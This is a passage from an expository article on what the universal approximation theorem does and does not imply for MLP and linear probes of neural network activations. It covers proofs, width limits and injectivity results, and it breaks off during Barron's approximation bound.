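# What the universal approximation theorem does and does not say about probes of neural networks

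## What is a probe, and why is the universal approximation theorem cited about it?

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called the activation, that the next layer works from. In a large language model, this list usually has thousands of entries for each word or piece of a word, and nobody assigned them meanings. Probing is one way to find out what information the activation contains. A researcher picks a property of the input, such as a word's part of speech or the state of a square on a game board, and trains a small separate model, the probe, to predict this target property from the activation alone. When the probe predicts well, researchers commonly take that as evidence that the network represents the property.

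Probing studies all follow much the same procedure. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) applied it to 25 language models, asking among other things where each model holds a word's inflection (plural, past tense and so on). They ran whole sentences through a model without changing its weights, and at every layer they saved the activation at the word of interest, or at its last piece if the model had split the word. Each saved activation, paired with the correct label, was one example. They fitted separate probes for each layer and scored them on test examples. For English inflection, their linear probes reached an accuracy of roughly 0.9 to 1.0 at every layer.

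Scoring on unseen examples matters because a probe can memorise its training labels without learning a rule that carries over to new cases. But the same word may appear in both training and testing, and the probe can then score well by recalling that word's label. Some researchers therefore also run control tasks, which use randomly assigned labels.

### Linear probes and MLP probes

A linear probe gives each label a score, a weighted sum of the activation's entries plus a constant, and predicts the label with the highest score. With two labels, this divides the space of activations in two with a flat surface. A linear probe cannot detect some simple properties. Suppose that two entries of the activation are each 0 or 1, and that the label is "yes" when exactly one of them is 1. The "yes" score minus the "no" score would have to be positive at (1,0) and (0,1) and negative at (0,0) and (1,1).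 But whatever the weights, this difference has the same sum over the first two points as over the last two, so no linear probe gets all four right.

An MLP probe (for "multilayer perceptron") has at least one hidden layer between the activation and the scores. The usual version is a two-layer ReLU network. For an activation $x$ with $d$ entries, a hidden layer of $m$ units and $k$ possible labels, it computes

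$$f(x) = W_2 \max(0,\; W_1 x + b_1) + b_2,$$

where $W_1$ is an $m \times d$ matrix, $W_2$ a $k \times m$ matrix, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ are lists of $m$ and $k$ constants. Each hidden unit takes its own weighted sum of the activation and replaces it with zero if it is negative; this clipping is the ReLU, or rectified linear unit. The scores are then weighted sums of what the hidden units let through. The number $m$ is the hidden width. In the example with two entries, a width of two is enough: $\max(0, x_1 + x_2) - 2\max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ equals 1 when exactly one entry is 1, and 0 in the other cases.

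Training has to set $m(d+1) + k(m+1)$ parameters. Li and Subramani used a width of 64, and one of the models they probed, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, has activations with 4,096 entries. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) used 45 part-of-speech tags as labels. With these values, the hidden layer has 64 × 4,097 = 262,208 parameters and the output layer has 45 × 65 = 2,925, for a total of 265,133. A linear probe for the same task has 45 × 4,097 = 184,365. With 66 or more labels, the linear probe has more parameters than the probe with a hidden layer, so parameter count alone is a poor guide to which probe is more flexible. The count also grows quickly with width. Hewitt and Liang used 1,000 hidden units by default, and a probe of that width on Llama's activations would have 4,142,045 parameters with the same 45 labels.

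The names for these networks are inconsistent. "Two-layer network", "MLP-1" and "network with one hidden layer" can all mean the formula above, since the "two" counts weight matrices and the "1" counts hidden layers. Hewitt and Liang's "MLP-2" has two hidden layers, as does the "2-layer MLP" in Yoav Goldberg's tutorial *A Primer on Neural Network Models for Natural Language Processing* (2015). But the "2-layer MLP" in *Emergent World Representations* (2022), a study of a network trained on the board game Othello, has only one. The formula or the list of layer sizes shows how many hidden layers a network has.

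### From a theorem to "it can learn anything"

The universal approximation theorem guarantees, roughly, that a two-layer network can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded region as closely as desired, if its hidden layer is wide enough. George Cybenko published a version of it in 1989, as did Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White. An MLP probe is a two-layer network, and the rule that leads from the activation to the target property is a function, so the theorem seems to imply that some MLP probe can approximate that function, however complicated it is. This can suggest the stronger claim that an MLP probe can learn anything.

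That step goes from a hidden layer of any width to one of fixed width, and from representing a function to learning it. The theorem lets the hidden layer be as wide as the function requires, whereas a researcher chooses a width, such as 64 or 1,000 units, before training starts. The theorem is also about what a family of probes can *represent*, meaning that some setting of the weights computes the function. A probe *learns* the function if training on a finite sample finds weights that also predict well on unseen data. Goldberg's primer notes both limits when it states the theorem, which "does not state how large the hidden layer should be" and gives no indication of how hard it is to set the weights from data with a particular training algorithm.

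People nevertheless reason from "it can learn anything", or from something close to it, to three conclusions:

- (a) MLP probes can learn anything, so their success says nothing about the network.
- (b) MLP probes can learn anything, so their failure shows that the information is absent.
- (c) A strong enough probe measures all the information present.

If (a) and (b) were both true, an MLP probe would be informative only when it fails. This reasoning is easy to find in print, though few authors hold any of the three claims without qualification, and some of those who come closest supply the missing conditions themselves.

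### Success that says nothing

The best-known statement in the direction of (a) is by Hewitt and Liang, who asked whether an accurate probe shows that a representation encodes linguistic structure or only that the probe has learned the task. They observed that "a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn *any* task" from a representation. They did not appeal to the theorem, and their claim requires both enough training data and a lossless representation, meaning one from which the input could be recovered. Under those conditions the claim is sound, because if the activation determines the word and its context, then every property they determine is some function of the activation, and the only question left is whether the probe can find that function. Hewitt and Liang did not conclude that a probe's success is worthless. They compared probes to "craftspeople", whose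 results depend on their own skill as well as on the material, and proposed control tasks to gauge that skill.

Lee and Kondor (2026) use the theorem's vocabulary in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, where they write that a positive result "may be driven by the probe's expressive power" if the probe comes from an "arbitrary universal approximator" class. They add that families of bounded capacity are far from universal, but they mean finite-dimensional linear spaces, such as all polynomials up to a given degree, in which the sum of two members is also a member. Two-layer ReLU networks of a fixed width do not form such a space, because adding two of them generally requires a hidden layer twice as wide. Lee and Kondor's remark therefore does not settle how limited an ordinary MLP probe is.

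*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, makes the stronger claim that "a sufficiently expressive probe can achieve high accuracy by exploiting noise", even when the activations hold no information about the target property. This is certainly possible on the training examples, but the claim is much harder to defend for unseen ones. If the activations are independent of the label, no probe, however wide, predicts new labels better than guessing, except by luck. Barez and colleagues concede this later, when they attribute such an illusion to the limited size of the test set.

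So (a) claims too much even if we grant its premise. If a probe does well on enough new cases, the activations carry information about the target property, and no theorem about approximation changes that. But the network may have already computed the property, or it may have only passed along information from which the probe computed it. Barez and colleagues distinguish what is encoded in a representation from what can be computed from it, and most of the unease about MLP probes is about this difference.

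### Failure as proof of absence

Conclusion (b) appears mostly in appendices, where researchers check whether a linear probe has missed something. *The Geometric Alignment Tax* (2026) states as a rule that if a linear probe and an MLP probe both perform at chance, "the representation is genuinely uninformative". For the protein model ProtMamba, the linear probe scored 0.498 and the best non-linear probe 0.505, where guessing gives 0.5, and the paper describes the architecture as "informationally empty". The paper also reports results for a wider MLP, which gives the conclusion some further support. But the rule holds only if the probe would have found the information had it been there, and the probe's architecture can't establish that.

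*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) comes closer to supplying this. It tests whether a language model's activations indicate that a result in a source is numerically invalid, in a form that a probe trained in one subject area could also detect in another. An MLP probe with 256 hidden units stayed close to chance, with an AUC of 0.53 to 0.55 (AUC measures how well a score separates two classes, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The paper concludes that the absence is "not an artifact of probe expressiveness", and supports this with a positive control in which the same kind of probe reached 0.67 to 0.84 on a contrast in methodology. Probes trained and tested within a single subject area reached 0.995 in one of the models, so the paper claims only that a shared, transferable signal is missing.

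On the control, the methodology contrast, the linear probes did better than the MLP, with 0.83 against 0.67 in one model and 0.92 against 0.84 in the other. A single ReLU unit can reproduce any linear score on a bounded region if a constant is added to keep the unit's input positive and then subtracted at the output. The 256-unit probe could therefore represent the better solution, but training did not find it. A null result from the same probe is some evidence of absence, but the universal approximation theorem does not strengthen that evidence.

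*Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (2026), which probed language models for information about misconceptions, shows that which type of probe scores higher may depend on the data. With 565 examples, the MLP probe scored lower than the linear probe in 11 of 12 comparisons. On another dataset, with 15,384 examples, it scored higher in all 12, though never by much. The datasets differ in more than size, so the comparison only suggests that size matters. The paper notes that its smaller experiment does not rule out non-linear structure that a larger probe or more data could exploit. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026), a study of models that combine images and text, also notes that a more flexible probe is not always a stronger one, and it uses a separate experiment to support its suggestion that information about spatial relations is lost in the late layers. Barez and colleagues go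 further and list inferring that information is absent from low probe accuracy among the inappropriate uses of probing.

### The probe as a meter

The source usually associated with (c) is *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, by Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020). They treat probing as estimating mutual information, the amount by which knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about the target property, and so recommend the best-performing probe available, however complex. Researchers have long disputed this advice. But by their own derivation, a probe's performance gives only a lower bound on the mutual information, so when a probe performs poorly, we can't tell from its performance how much information it missed.

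Pimentel and colleagues cite Cybenko for a narrower purpose. They argue that the number of layers in a probe is a bad measure of how easily one can extract information, and remark that an MLP with one hidden layer "can represent any function over the unit cube", though perhaps only with "a very large number of hidden units". The theorem makes the weaker claim that such a network can approximate any continuous function. Pimentel and colleagues also say that learning some of the functions in their argument might take an unreasonably large dataset.

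Later papers sometimes drop the caveats. *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (2026) contrasts linear probes, which show what a linear readout can extract, with MLP probes, which "measure information present in some form". Its MLP probes had 128 hidden units, so they measured the information that a network of that size found with that training procedure. A wider or better-trained probe might have found more. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) makes the same point more carefully, saying that a more expressive probe *may* give a better estimate of whether the information is present at all.

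### Decodable and used

All three conclusions are about whether the target property is decodable, meaning that it can be recovered from the activations. They don't establish whether the network uses it. A layer may carry information left over from earlier processing that later computation doesn't use. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found a clear case in image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could accurately recover the count from the activations at the objects' positions, but replacing those activations with ones from another input no longer affected the model's answer. In the middle layers, the replacement flipped answers even though probes recovered little about the count.

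Using a weaker probe does not close this gap. *Representation in large language models* (2025), a philosophical treatment, argues that a probe's ability to decode some information does not entail that the later layers can exploit it. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) gives evidence for this from small models trained on balanced brackets. Nesting depth was strongly decodable, yet deleting the part of the activation that the depth probe relied on had almost no effect on the models' behaviour. Neither a successful linear probe nor a successful MLP probe shows whether the model uses the information, and the universal approximation theorem has no bearing on that question because it is about what the probe can compute.

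## What exactly does the theorem guarantee?

To state the universal approximation theorem exactly, write $g$ for a two-layer ReLU network with $m$ hidden units and one score as its output:

$$g(x) = c_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{m} c_i \max(0,\; w_i \cdot x + b_i).$$

Let $K$ be a compact set of activations, meaning that it is bounded and includes its own boundary. For every continuous function $f$ on $K$ and every error $\varepsilon > 0$, there exist a width $m$ and weights $c_i$, $w_i$ and $b_i$ such that

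$$|g(x) - f(x)| < \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } x \in K.$$

The bound holds at every point of $K$, not just on average. The theorem also covers probes with several scores, because one can approximate each score separately and put all the hidden units in one layer.

The first proofs were for hidden units other than the ReLU. Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, allowed any continuous function that tends to 0 far to the left and to 1 far to the right. Cybenko assumed that some continuous function could not be approximated and derived a contradiction, which proves that a suitable network exists without constructing one. Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, allowed any non-decreasing function that runs from 0 to 1, even one with jumps. This covers ReLU networks indirectly, because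 $\max(0,t) - \max(0,t-1)$ is a ramp from 0 to 1, so two ReLU units can replace one ramp unit. Hornik (1991) proved the result for any continuous function that is bounded and not constant.

*Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function* (Leshno, Lin and colleagues, 1993) gave the exact condition. Apart from mild regularity conditions, the function that the hidden units apply can be anything except a polynomial. If every unit squares its input, for example, the network is a polynomial of degree at most two, and adding units can't bring it arbitrarily close to $x^3$. The ReLU is not a polynomial, so the theorem covers it. Leshno and colleagues stressed that the constants $b_i$ matter too. Without them, doubling the input of a ReLU network would double $g(x) - c_0$, however wide the network was. Allan Pinkus, a coauthor of the 1993 paper,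 later reviewed this literature in *Approximation theory of the MLP model in neural networks* (1999). *On shallow feedforward neural networks with inputs from a topological space* (2025) still describes the 1993 theorem as the most general result in the area.

Like neural networks, polynomials are universal approximators if their degree can grow, and so are decision trees. *Universal Approximation* (Sutherland, 2025) notes that people say neural networks can do anything more often than they say it about decision trees.

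### A proof in one dimension

With a single input, the ReLU case takes only a few lines to prove. Let $f$ be continuous on the interval from 0 to 1. Choose marks $0 = t_0 < t_1 < \dots < t_m = 1$ and join the points $(t_i, f(t_i))$ with straight lines, where $s_i$ is the slope of the line from $t_{i-1}$ to $t_i$. The resulting graph is a ReLU network with $m$ hidden units:

$$g(x) = f(0) + s_1 \max(0,\; x - t_0) + \sum_{i=2}^{m} (s_i - s_{i-1}) \max(0,\; x - t_{i-1}).$$

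Each unit outputs zero until $x$ passes its threshold, then changes the slope of the graph to that of the next line segment.

Because $f$ is continuous on a closed interval, there is a distance $\delta$ such that $f$ changes by less than $\varepsilon$ between any two points at most $\delta$ apart. We place neighbouring marks at most $\delta$ apart. For $x$ between two neighbouring marks, $g(x)$ is a weighted average of the values of $f$ at those marks. Both values are within $\varepsilon$ of $f(x)$, so their average is too.

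Take $f(x) = x^2$ and marks at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The four slopes are 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75, which gives

$$g(x) = 0.25\max(0,x) + 0.5\max(0,x-0.25) + 0.5\max(0,x-0.5) + 0.5\max(0,x-0.75).$$

At $x = 0.6$ the network outputs 0.15 + 0.175 + 0.05 = 0.375, while the true value is 0.36. The error is largest halfway between marks, at 1/64, or about 0.016. With $m$ pieces of equal width, the largest error is $1/(4m^2)$, so 16 units reduce it to less than 0.001 and 500 units reduce it to one millionth. The largest error can't reach zero with any finite number of units, because a finite number of straight pieces can't form a parabola.

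### From one dimension to many

With $d$ inputs, each hidden unit still responds only to one weighted sum, so the proof builds $f$ out of *ridge functions*, which have the form $p(a \cdot x)$: they vary along a single direction $a$ and are constant across it. The product of two entries, for example, is a difference of two ridge functions:

$$x_1 x_2 = \tfrac{1}{4}(x_1 + x_2)^2 - \tfrac{1}{4}(x_1 - x_2)^2.$$

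If both entries lie between 0 and 1, each of the two sums ranges over an interval of length two. With eight hidden units for the square of each sum, spaced 0.25 apart as before, 16 units are enough to compute the product to within 1/256.

The general argument builds on the one-dimensional construction. By Weierstrass's theorem for several variables, some polynomial is within $\varepsilon/2$ of $f$ everywhere on $K$. Every polynomial in $d$ variables is a sum $p_1(a_1 \cdot x) + \dots + p_r(a_r \cdot x)$, where each $p_i$ is a polynomial in one variable. Since $K$ is bounded, each $a_i \cdot x$ stays within some interval, and there the one-dimensional construction approximates $p_i$ to within $\varepsilon/(2r)$. The errors add up to at most $\varepsilon$, and a slightly finer spacing makes the total strictly less than $\varepsilon$. The width of the network is the sum of the widths of its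 $r$ parts.

Leshno and colleagues remark that the ridge functions seem to be the harder part of the problem. The reason is the number of directions they require. Hutter's construction in *Introduction to Neural Network Approximation Theory* uses one set of directions for all polynomials up to a given degree. For polynomials of degree three in 4,096 variables, the size of an activation in Llama 3.1 8B, the set has about 11.5 billion directions, each needing its own hidden units.

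### The width comes last

For probing, the order of the quantifiers in the theorem matters more than anything in its proof. The theorem guarantees that for any function $f$ and error $\varepsilon$, there is a width $m$ large enough to approximate $f$ to within $\varepsilon$. This width can depend on both $f$ and $\varepsilon$. It would be a much stronger claim that a single width works for every function and every error. That claim is false for two-layer ReLU networks, just as no single integer is larger than every number, even though each number has a larger integer.

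In Hutter's notation, $\mathcal{M}_m$ is the set of functions that networks with $m$ hidden units can compute, and the theorem is about the union $\mathcal{M}_1 \cup \mathcal{M}_2 \cup \mathcal{M}_3 \cup \dots$ over all widths. Each set contains the one before, since a network can ignore a unit by giving it an output weight of zero. The union contains functions arbitrarily close to every continuous function, but no single $\mathcal{M}_m$ does. A probe with 64 hidden units belongs to $\mathcal{M}_{64}$, and the theorem gives no information about how much of the union lies in $\mathcal{M}_{64}$. Even with one input, a network cannot come arbitrarily close to a function that has many more turns than the network has hidden units.

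Some universal approximation theorems bound a network's width but let its number of layers grow. Kim, Min and Park (2023), in *Minimum Width for Universal Approximation Using ReLU Networks on Compact Domain*, showed that for $d$ inputs and $k$ outputs, a width equal to the largest of $d$, $k$ and 2 is enough if the network can have as many layers as it needs and the error only has to be small on average. Hutter describes a network of fixed size, with two hidden layers, that can approximate every continuous function because its hidden units apply a specially designed function that in effect contains a catalogue of all the functions the network might need. An ordinary ReLU probe has a fixed number of layers and a fixed width, and its units contain no such catalogue.

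### What the theorem leaves open

Cybenko ended the 1989 paper by asking how many units an approximation of a given quality needs, and suspected that most problems would require "astronomical numbers of terms". Later work partly supports this. Hutter's tutorial includes a lower bound for functions of $d$ variables whose first derivatives are of limited size. For every width $m$, there is such a function that no network of that width can approximate with an error below a constant times $m^{-1/(d-1)}$. Halving this bound requires multiplying the width by $2^{d-1}$, which for $d = 4{,}096$ is a number with 1,233 digits. But this is the worst case, and for functions whose Fourier transform meets a certain condition, the error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$ in any number of dimensions, so quadrupling the width halves it. A target property might resemble either case, and we can't determine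 which from the universal approximation theorem.

The theorem sets no limit on the size of the weights either. If two activations lie a distance $\delta$ apart and the probe must score one $-1$ and the other $+1$, its output has to rise with an average slope of $2/\delta$ between them. When $\delta$ is small, this takes either large weights or very many small ones.

The theorem also doesn't provide a way to find the weights. Leshno and colleagues write that their paper "does not concern learning", and Sutherland notes that finding the best weights is NP-hard in general even for a single ReLU unit trained with squared error, so there is probably no efficient method that works in all cases. Sutherland also shows that a universal family can separate any finite set of points into two classes in every possible way, so no fixed number of training examples is enough to learn every function the family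 can approximate.

Hornik and colleagues concluded that if a network fails in some application, the cause must be inadequate learning, too few hidden units, or the lack of a deterministic relationship between input and target. Only the last of these concerns the information in the input. So one of the founding papers already gives a reason not to treat a probe's failure as proof that the information is absent.

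Finally, the theorem guarantees nothing outside $K$. The four-unit network for $x^2$ continues past $x = 1$ in a straight line with slope 1.75, so at $x = 10$ it outputs 16.75 instead of 100. Adding more units between 0 and 1 would not help. Kim and colleagues cite a general result that two-layer ReLU networks are universal on bounded regions but not on all of space, even if the error only has to be small on average. This matters for a probe when it is applied to activations from a kind of text that was missing from its training data.

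### Labels that jump

A target property usually takes separate values, such as noun or verb, whereas the theorem is about continuous functions. This turns out to be a smaller obstacle than it looks. Suppose that the activations of the two classes form disjoint compact sets $V$ and $W$. Let $\rho_V(x)$ be the distance from $x$ to the nearest point of $V$, and $\rho_W(x)$ the distance to the nearest point of $W$. Then

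$$h(x) = \frac{\rho_V(x) - \rho_W(x)}{\rho_V(x) + \rho_W(x)}$$

is continuous, because the two distances are never both zero. It equals $-1$ everywhere on $V$ and $+1$ everywhere on $W$. A network that stays within 0.9 of $h$ already has the correct sign at every activation in both classes. Classification therefore needs only a crude approximation, although $h$ may be a very complicated function if the two classes wind around each other.

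Where the classes touch, a continuous score has to make mistakes near the boundary. Cybenko proved that the volume of the region where it makes mistakes can be made as small as desired. That region could still contain many of a model's activations, because the activations may fill very little volume, and any finite set of them has zero volume. Hornik and colleagues measured the region by the probability that an input falls into it, which is what matters to a researcher testing a probe on new examples.

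If two inputs with different labels have exactly the same activation, no probe can classify both correctly, however wide it is. For a finite set of inputs, this is the only case that extra width cannot fix, because finite sets are compact.

### Any labels on any n points

A two-layer ReLU network can exactly fit any real-valued labels on a finite set of distinct activations. For $n$ activations $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with labels $y_1, \dots, y_n$, $n - 1$ hidden units are enough for the network to output exactly $y_i$ at every $x_i$.

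To build it, choose a direction $a$ and project each activation onto it, which gives the numbers $z_i = a \cdot x_i$. Two activations land on the same number only if $a$ is perpendicular to the difference between them. The directions to avoid thus form a finite number of flat surfaces through the origin, and a direction drawn at random misses all of them with probability one. Now number the activations so that $z_1 < z_2 < \dots < z_n$, and join the points $(z_i, y_i)$ with straight lines as in the one-dimensional proof. There are $n - 1$ lines with slopes $s_1, \dots, s_{n-1}$, and with $s_0 = 0$ the network is

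$$g(x) = y_1 + \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} (s_i - s_{i-1}) \max(0,\; a \cdot x - z_i).$$

The "exactly one of two" property, which no linear probe can compute, is a small example. The direction $a = (1, 2)$ maps the points (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1) to 0, 1, 2 and 3, and their labels are 0, 1, 1 and 0. The slopes between successive points are 1, 0 and $-1$, so with $z = x_1 + 2x_2$ the network is $\max(0,z) - \max(0,z-1) - \max(0,z-2)$. It uses three hidden units for four points, although two units chosen to fit the problem are enough. The construction generally uses more units than needed, and much narrower networks can often memorise the same labels.

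Hornik and colleagues used the same projection in 1989 to fit $n$ points with $n$ squashing units, and Hutter gives a version with $n$ units that use any continuous non-polynomial activation function. In the ReLU version, the probe's hidden layer depends on the activations being probed but not on their labels, so it can be fitted to a different property, or to random labels, by changing only the output weights.

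A network like this works as a lookup table. It orders the known activations along an arbitrary direction and interpolates between the labels of neighbouring ones, so there is no reason to expect correct answers on new cases. A probe with 9,999 hidden units can represent any labelling of 10,000 training examples, and this ability alone is no reason to think the probe has found anything in the network under study.

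### Different prompts, different activations

The remaining condition is that the activations be distinct. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that, under certain assumptions, any two different prompts to a decoder-only transformer have different activations at their last token with probability one. Decoder-only transformers are the usual architecture of large language models, and in them the activation at each token (a word or piece of a word) depends only on that token and the ones before it. The result may be surprising, since a language model's layers discard and merge information in many ways.

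The proof assumes that the vocabulary and prompt length are finite and that the model's initial parameters are drawn from a continuous distribution, such as a Gaussian. All the model's components must be real-analytic, which means that a power series describes them exactly near any point. Common activation functions such as tanh and GELU qualify, but ReLU does not, because it has a corner at zero. Training must take finitely many gradient descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1, on the full dataset or batches of it, whereas developers usually train large models with adaptive variants of gradient descent, such as Adam.

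For any two different prompts, the squared distance between their activations is a real-analytic function of the model's parameters, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of zero volume. It is not zero everywhere, because some parameters give the two prompts different activations, for instance by making the last token attend to the first place where the prompts differ. Randomly drawn parameters therefore give them different activations with probability one. This remains true after training, because a step of gradient descent does not map a region of positive volume into a set of zero volume. Since there are finitely many pairs of prompts, the result holds for all of them at once.

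One can still force a collision by hand, for example by giving two tokens exactly the same embedding (the list of numbers that represents a token at the model's input). Rounding is a more practical concern, because the theorem assumes exact real numbers. At 16 bits per entry, the 4,096 entries of a Llama 3.1 8B activation can take $2^{65{,}536}$ combinations of values. With the vocabulary of 128,255 tokens that Nikolaou and colleagues give for this model, once prompts are 3,863 tokens long, there are more possible prompts than combinations, so some long prompts must collide in a computer.

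Such collisions appear to be extremely rare. Nikolaou and colleagues took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text, Python code and other sources, and compared the last-token activations of every pair, about five billion comparisons. They counted a distance below 0.000001 as a collision and found none in any model or layer. The closest pair in Llama 3.1 8B was 0.001 apart in the first layer, 0.129 in the middle layer and 0.620 in the last. They then took the ten prompts whose activations were closest together and appended every token in the vocabulary to each of them. They report comparing more than 343 billion pairs per model in this test, again without a collision. Storing the model's weights at four or eight bits did not produce any either. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) also reports no collisions in Llama 3 and Qwen models, even after rounding the activations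 to eight bits.

The tests cover a tiny fraction of all possible pairs, but they used ordinary text, as most probing studies do. The information can also be recovered in practice, at least from the activations at all positions of a layer. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote an algorithm that correctly recovered every token of 100 prompts, each 20 tokens long, from the small model GPT-2. It works from left to right, running candidate tokens through the model until one reproduces the observed activation. A probe can't run the model, so it is limited to what its own weights can compute.

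### Everything is decodable at some width

Together, these results give the strongest defensible version of "a probe can decode anything". Under the assumptions of Nikolaou and colleagues, the last-token activations of any finite set of $N$ prompts are almost surely distinct. So for any property of those prompts, some two-layer ReLU network with $N - 1$ hidden units computes the property from the activation without error. The property can be the grammatical number of the subject, whether the count of the letter "e" is prime, or the outcome of a coin tossed once for each prompt.

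The text up to that token does have to determine the property. In the sentence "The old man the boats", the word "man" is a verb, but only the words after it show this. The activation at "man" is the same as in "The old man slept", where "man" is a noun, so no probe of any width can tell from that activation whether the word is a verb or a noun.

To cover every prompt of exactly 20 tokens, the construction needs one fewer hidden unit than there are prompts. Mistral 7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which gives $32{,}000^{20} \approx 1.3 \times 10^{90}$ hidden units. Llama's vocabulary gives $128{,}255^{20} \approx 1.5 \times 10^{102}$. The observable universe contains about $10^{80}$ atoms. A probe from a more efficient construction would still be far too large to build, because there are $2^N$ ways to label $N$ prompts yes or no, and a probe that can represent all of them needs at least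 $N$ bits of parameters. With 32-bit parameters, a two-layer probe on Llama's activations would still need about $10^{97}$ hidden units.

At this level of generality, when a probe fails to find a property of the text so far, it is wrong to conclude that the information is absent. Nikolaou and colleagues write that if a probe fails, "it is not because the information is missing". Pimentel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using mutual information.

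The corollary also implies that the mere existence of a decoder is no evidence that a language model has learned anything. The injectivity theorem holds even for a model with random parameters, so at sufficient width, anything that one can decode from a trained model one can also decode from an untrained one. But neither theorem gives any reason to expect a probe of 64 units to predict well on new sentences, so this objection does not apply to a probe that does.

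## What can a network of small fixed width not represent?

Two short proofs show why no fixed width is enough for every continuous function. The first applies when the hidden layer has fewer units than the activation has entries, $m < d$, as with a probe of 64 or 1,000 units on Llama's 4,096-entry activations. The second applies at any width.

### Directions that the hidden layer ignores

A hidden unit receives only the weighted sum $w_i \cdot x + b_i$. If $m < d$, there are fewer weight vectors than dimensions, so some direction is perpendicular to all of them. Let $u$ be a vector of length 1 in that direction. Then $w_i \cdot (x + tu) = w_i \cdot x$ for every unit and every number $t$, so moving the activation along $u$ can't change the output. At least $d - m$ independent directions have this property. For a 64-unit probe on Llama, that is at least 4,032 out of 4,096.

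Suppose the target is the squared length $\|x\|^2 = x_1^2 + \dots + x_d^2$, on the ball of activations no longer than 1. The target is 0 at the origin and 1 at $u$, but the probe gives both points the same output, so its error is at least 1/2 at one of them. A probe that ignores the activation and always outputs 1/2 has a largest error of exactly 1/2, so a probe with 4,095 hidden units cannot have a smaller largest error than that.

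Kim and colleagues use the squared length to make this point about networks of any depth, since later layers receive only the first layer's output. The argument also holds for any activation function. *The Expressive Power of Neural Networks* (Pu, Wang and colleagues, 2017) shows that other functions are also out of reach for narrow ReLU networks. For each continuous function on the cube $[-1,1]^d$ that is "not constant along any direction", there is a positive average error that no ReLU network narrower than $d$ can get below.

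The worst case may be rare, though. Two hidden units can compute $|a \cdot x|$ for a direction $a$, which is zero at the origin and positive at every unit vector that isn't orthogonal to $a$. So even a two-unit probe can distinguish the origin from a randomly drawn unit vector with probability one. A researcher who scores a probe on test examples cares about typical activations, and we need to specify a distribution to say which activations are typical.

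Suppose that the entries of $x$ are independent standard Gaussians. Split $x$ into a part $p$ that lies in the span of the weight vectors, which has at most $m$ dimensions, and a remainder $q$ perpendicular to it. Then $\|x\|^2 = \|p\|^2 + \|q\|^2$. The probe's output depends only on $p$, and $q$ is independent of $p$, so the output carries no information about $\|q\|^2$. The square of a standard Gaussian has variance 2, so $\|x\|^2$ has variance $2d$ and $\|q\|^2$ has variance at least $2(d-m)$. Whatever the probe computes from $p$, the share of the variance it explains is at most

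$$1 - \frac{2(d-m)}{2d} = \frac{m}{d}.$$

For $d = 4{,}096$, a network with $m = 64$ units can explain at most 1.6% of the variance, and one with 1,000 units at most 24%. Explaining 90% takes at least 3,687 units. If the label is whether the squared length exceeds its median, the best possible accuracy under a normal approximation is $\tfrac12 + \arcsin(\sqrt{m/d})/\pi$. This is about 54% for 64 units, barely above chance, and 66% for 1,000, even though the activation completely determines the label.

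### Counting bends along a line

A hidden layer wider than the activation can depend on every direction, but its width still limits what it can represent. Along a straight line $x = a + tv$ through the space of activations, the input to each unit is a linear function of $t$. It crosses zero at most once, so each unit switches on or off at most once. With $m$ hidden units, the probe's output along the line therefore has at most $m$ bends and $m + 1$ straight pieces.

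Now place $n$ activations along the line, with labels that alternate between "yes" and "no". To get them all right, the "yes" score minus the "no" score must be positive at one point, negative at the next, and so on. Somewhere in each of the $n - 1$ gaps it must rise or fall, in alternation, and a straight piece can't do both. So the output needs at least $n - 1$ pieces, which gives $m + 1 \ge n - 1$, or

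$$m \ge n - 2.$$

A 64-unit probe can fit at most 66 alternating labels on a line, and a 5,000-unit probe can fit at most 5,002. The lookup-table construction fits any labels on $n$ points with $n - 1$ units, which is at most one more than the minimum needed for alternating labels on a line.

The same count rules out approximation. The function $\cos(\pi N x_1)$ alternates between 1 and $-1$ at $N + 1$ equally spaced points as $x_1$ goes from 0 to 1. A network with fewer than $N - 1$ hidden units must have the wrong sign, or a score of zero, at one of these points. Its largest error is therefore at least 1, which is no better than always outputting zero. For any fixed width, this happens once $N$ is large enough. The function depends on only one entry of the activation, so the difficulty doesn't come from high dimension.

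This second proof relies on the ReLU. Mao and Xu (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Really Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?*, give a formula built from cosines and rounding down that has only three adjustable numbers and is universal on the interval from 0 to 1, much like Hutter's network of fixed size. A smaller error requires more digits in those three numbers, so Mao and Xu count bits instead of parameters when they compare approximation methods.

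### How fast the error falls with width

Neither proof says how much width an ordinary function needs. The most encouraging answer comes from Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*. It applies to functions that are mixtures of waves $e^{i\omega \cdot x}$, where $\tilde f(\omega)$ is the amount of each wave and the length of $\omega$ measures how rapidly the wave oscillates. Barron's condition is that

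$$C_f = \int \|\omega\|\, |\tilde f(\omega)|\, d\omega$$

is finite, so that rapid waves make up only a small part of the mixture. Mukherjee and Talukdar (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks*, state the resulting bound with its constants. For any probability distribution on a ball of radius $R$, some network with $m + 1$ sigmoidal units has a mean squared error of at most

$$\frac{4R^2 C_f^2}{m}.$$

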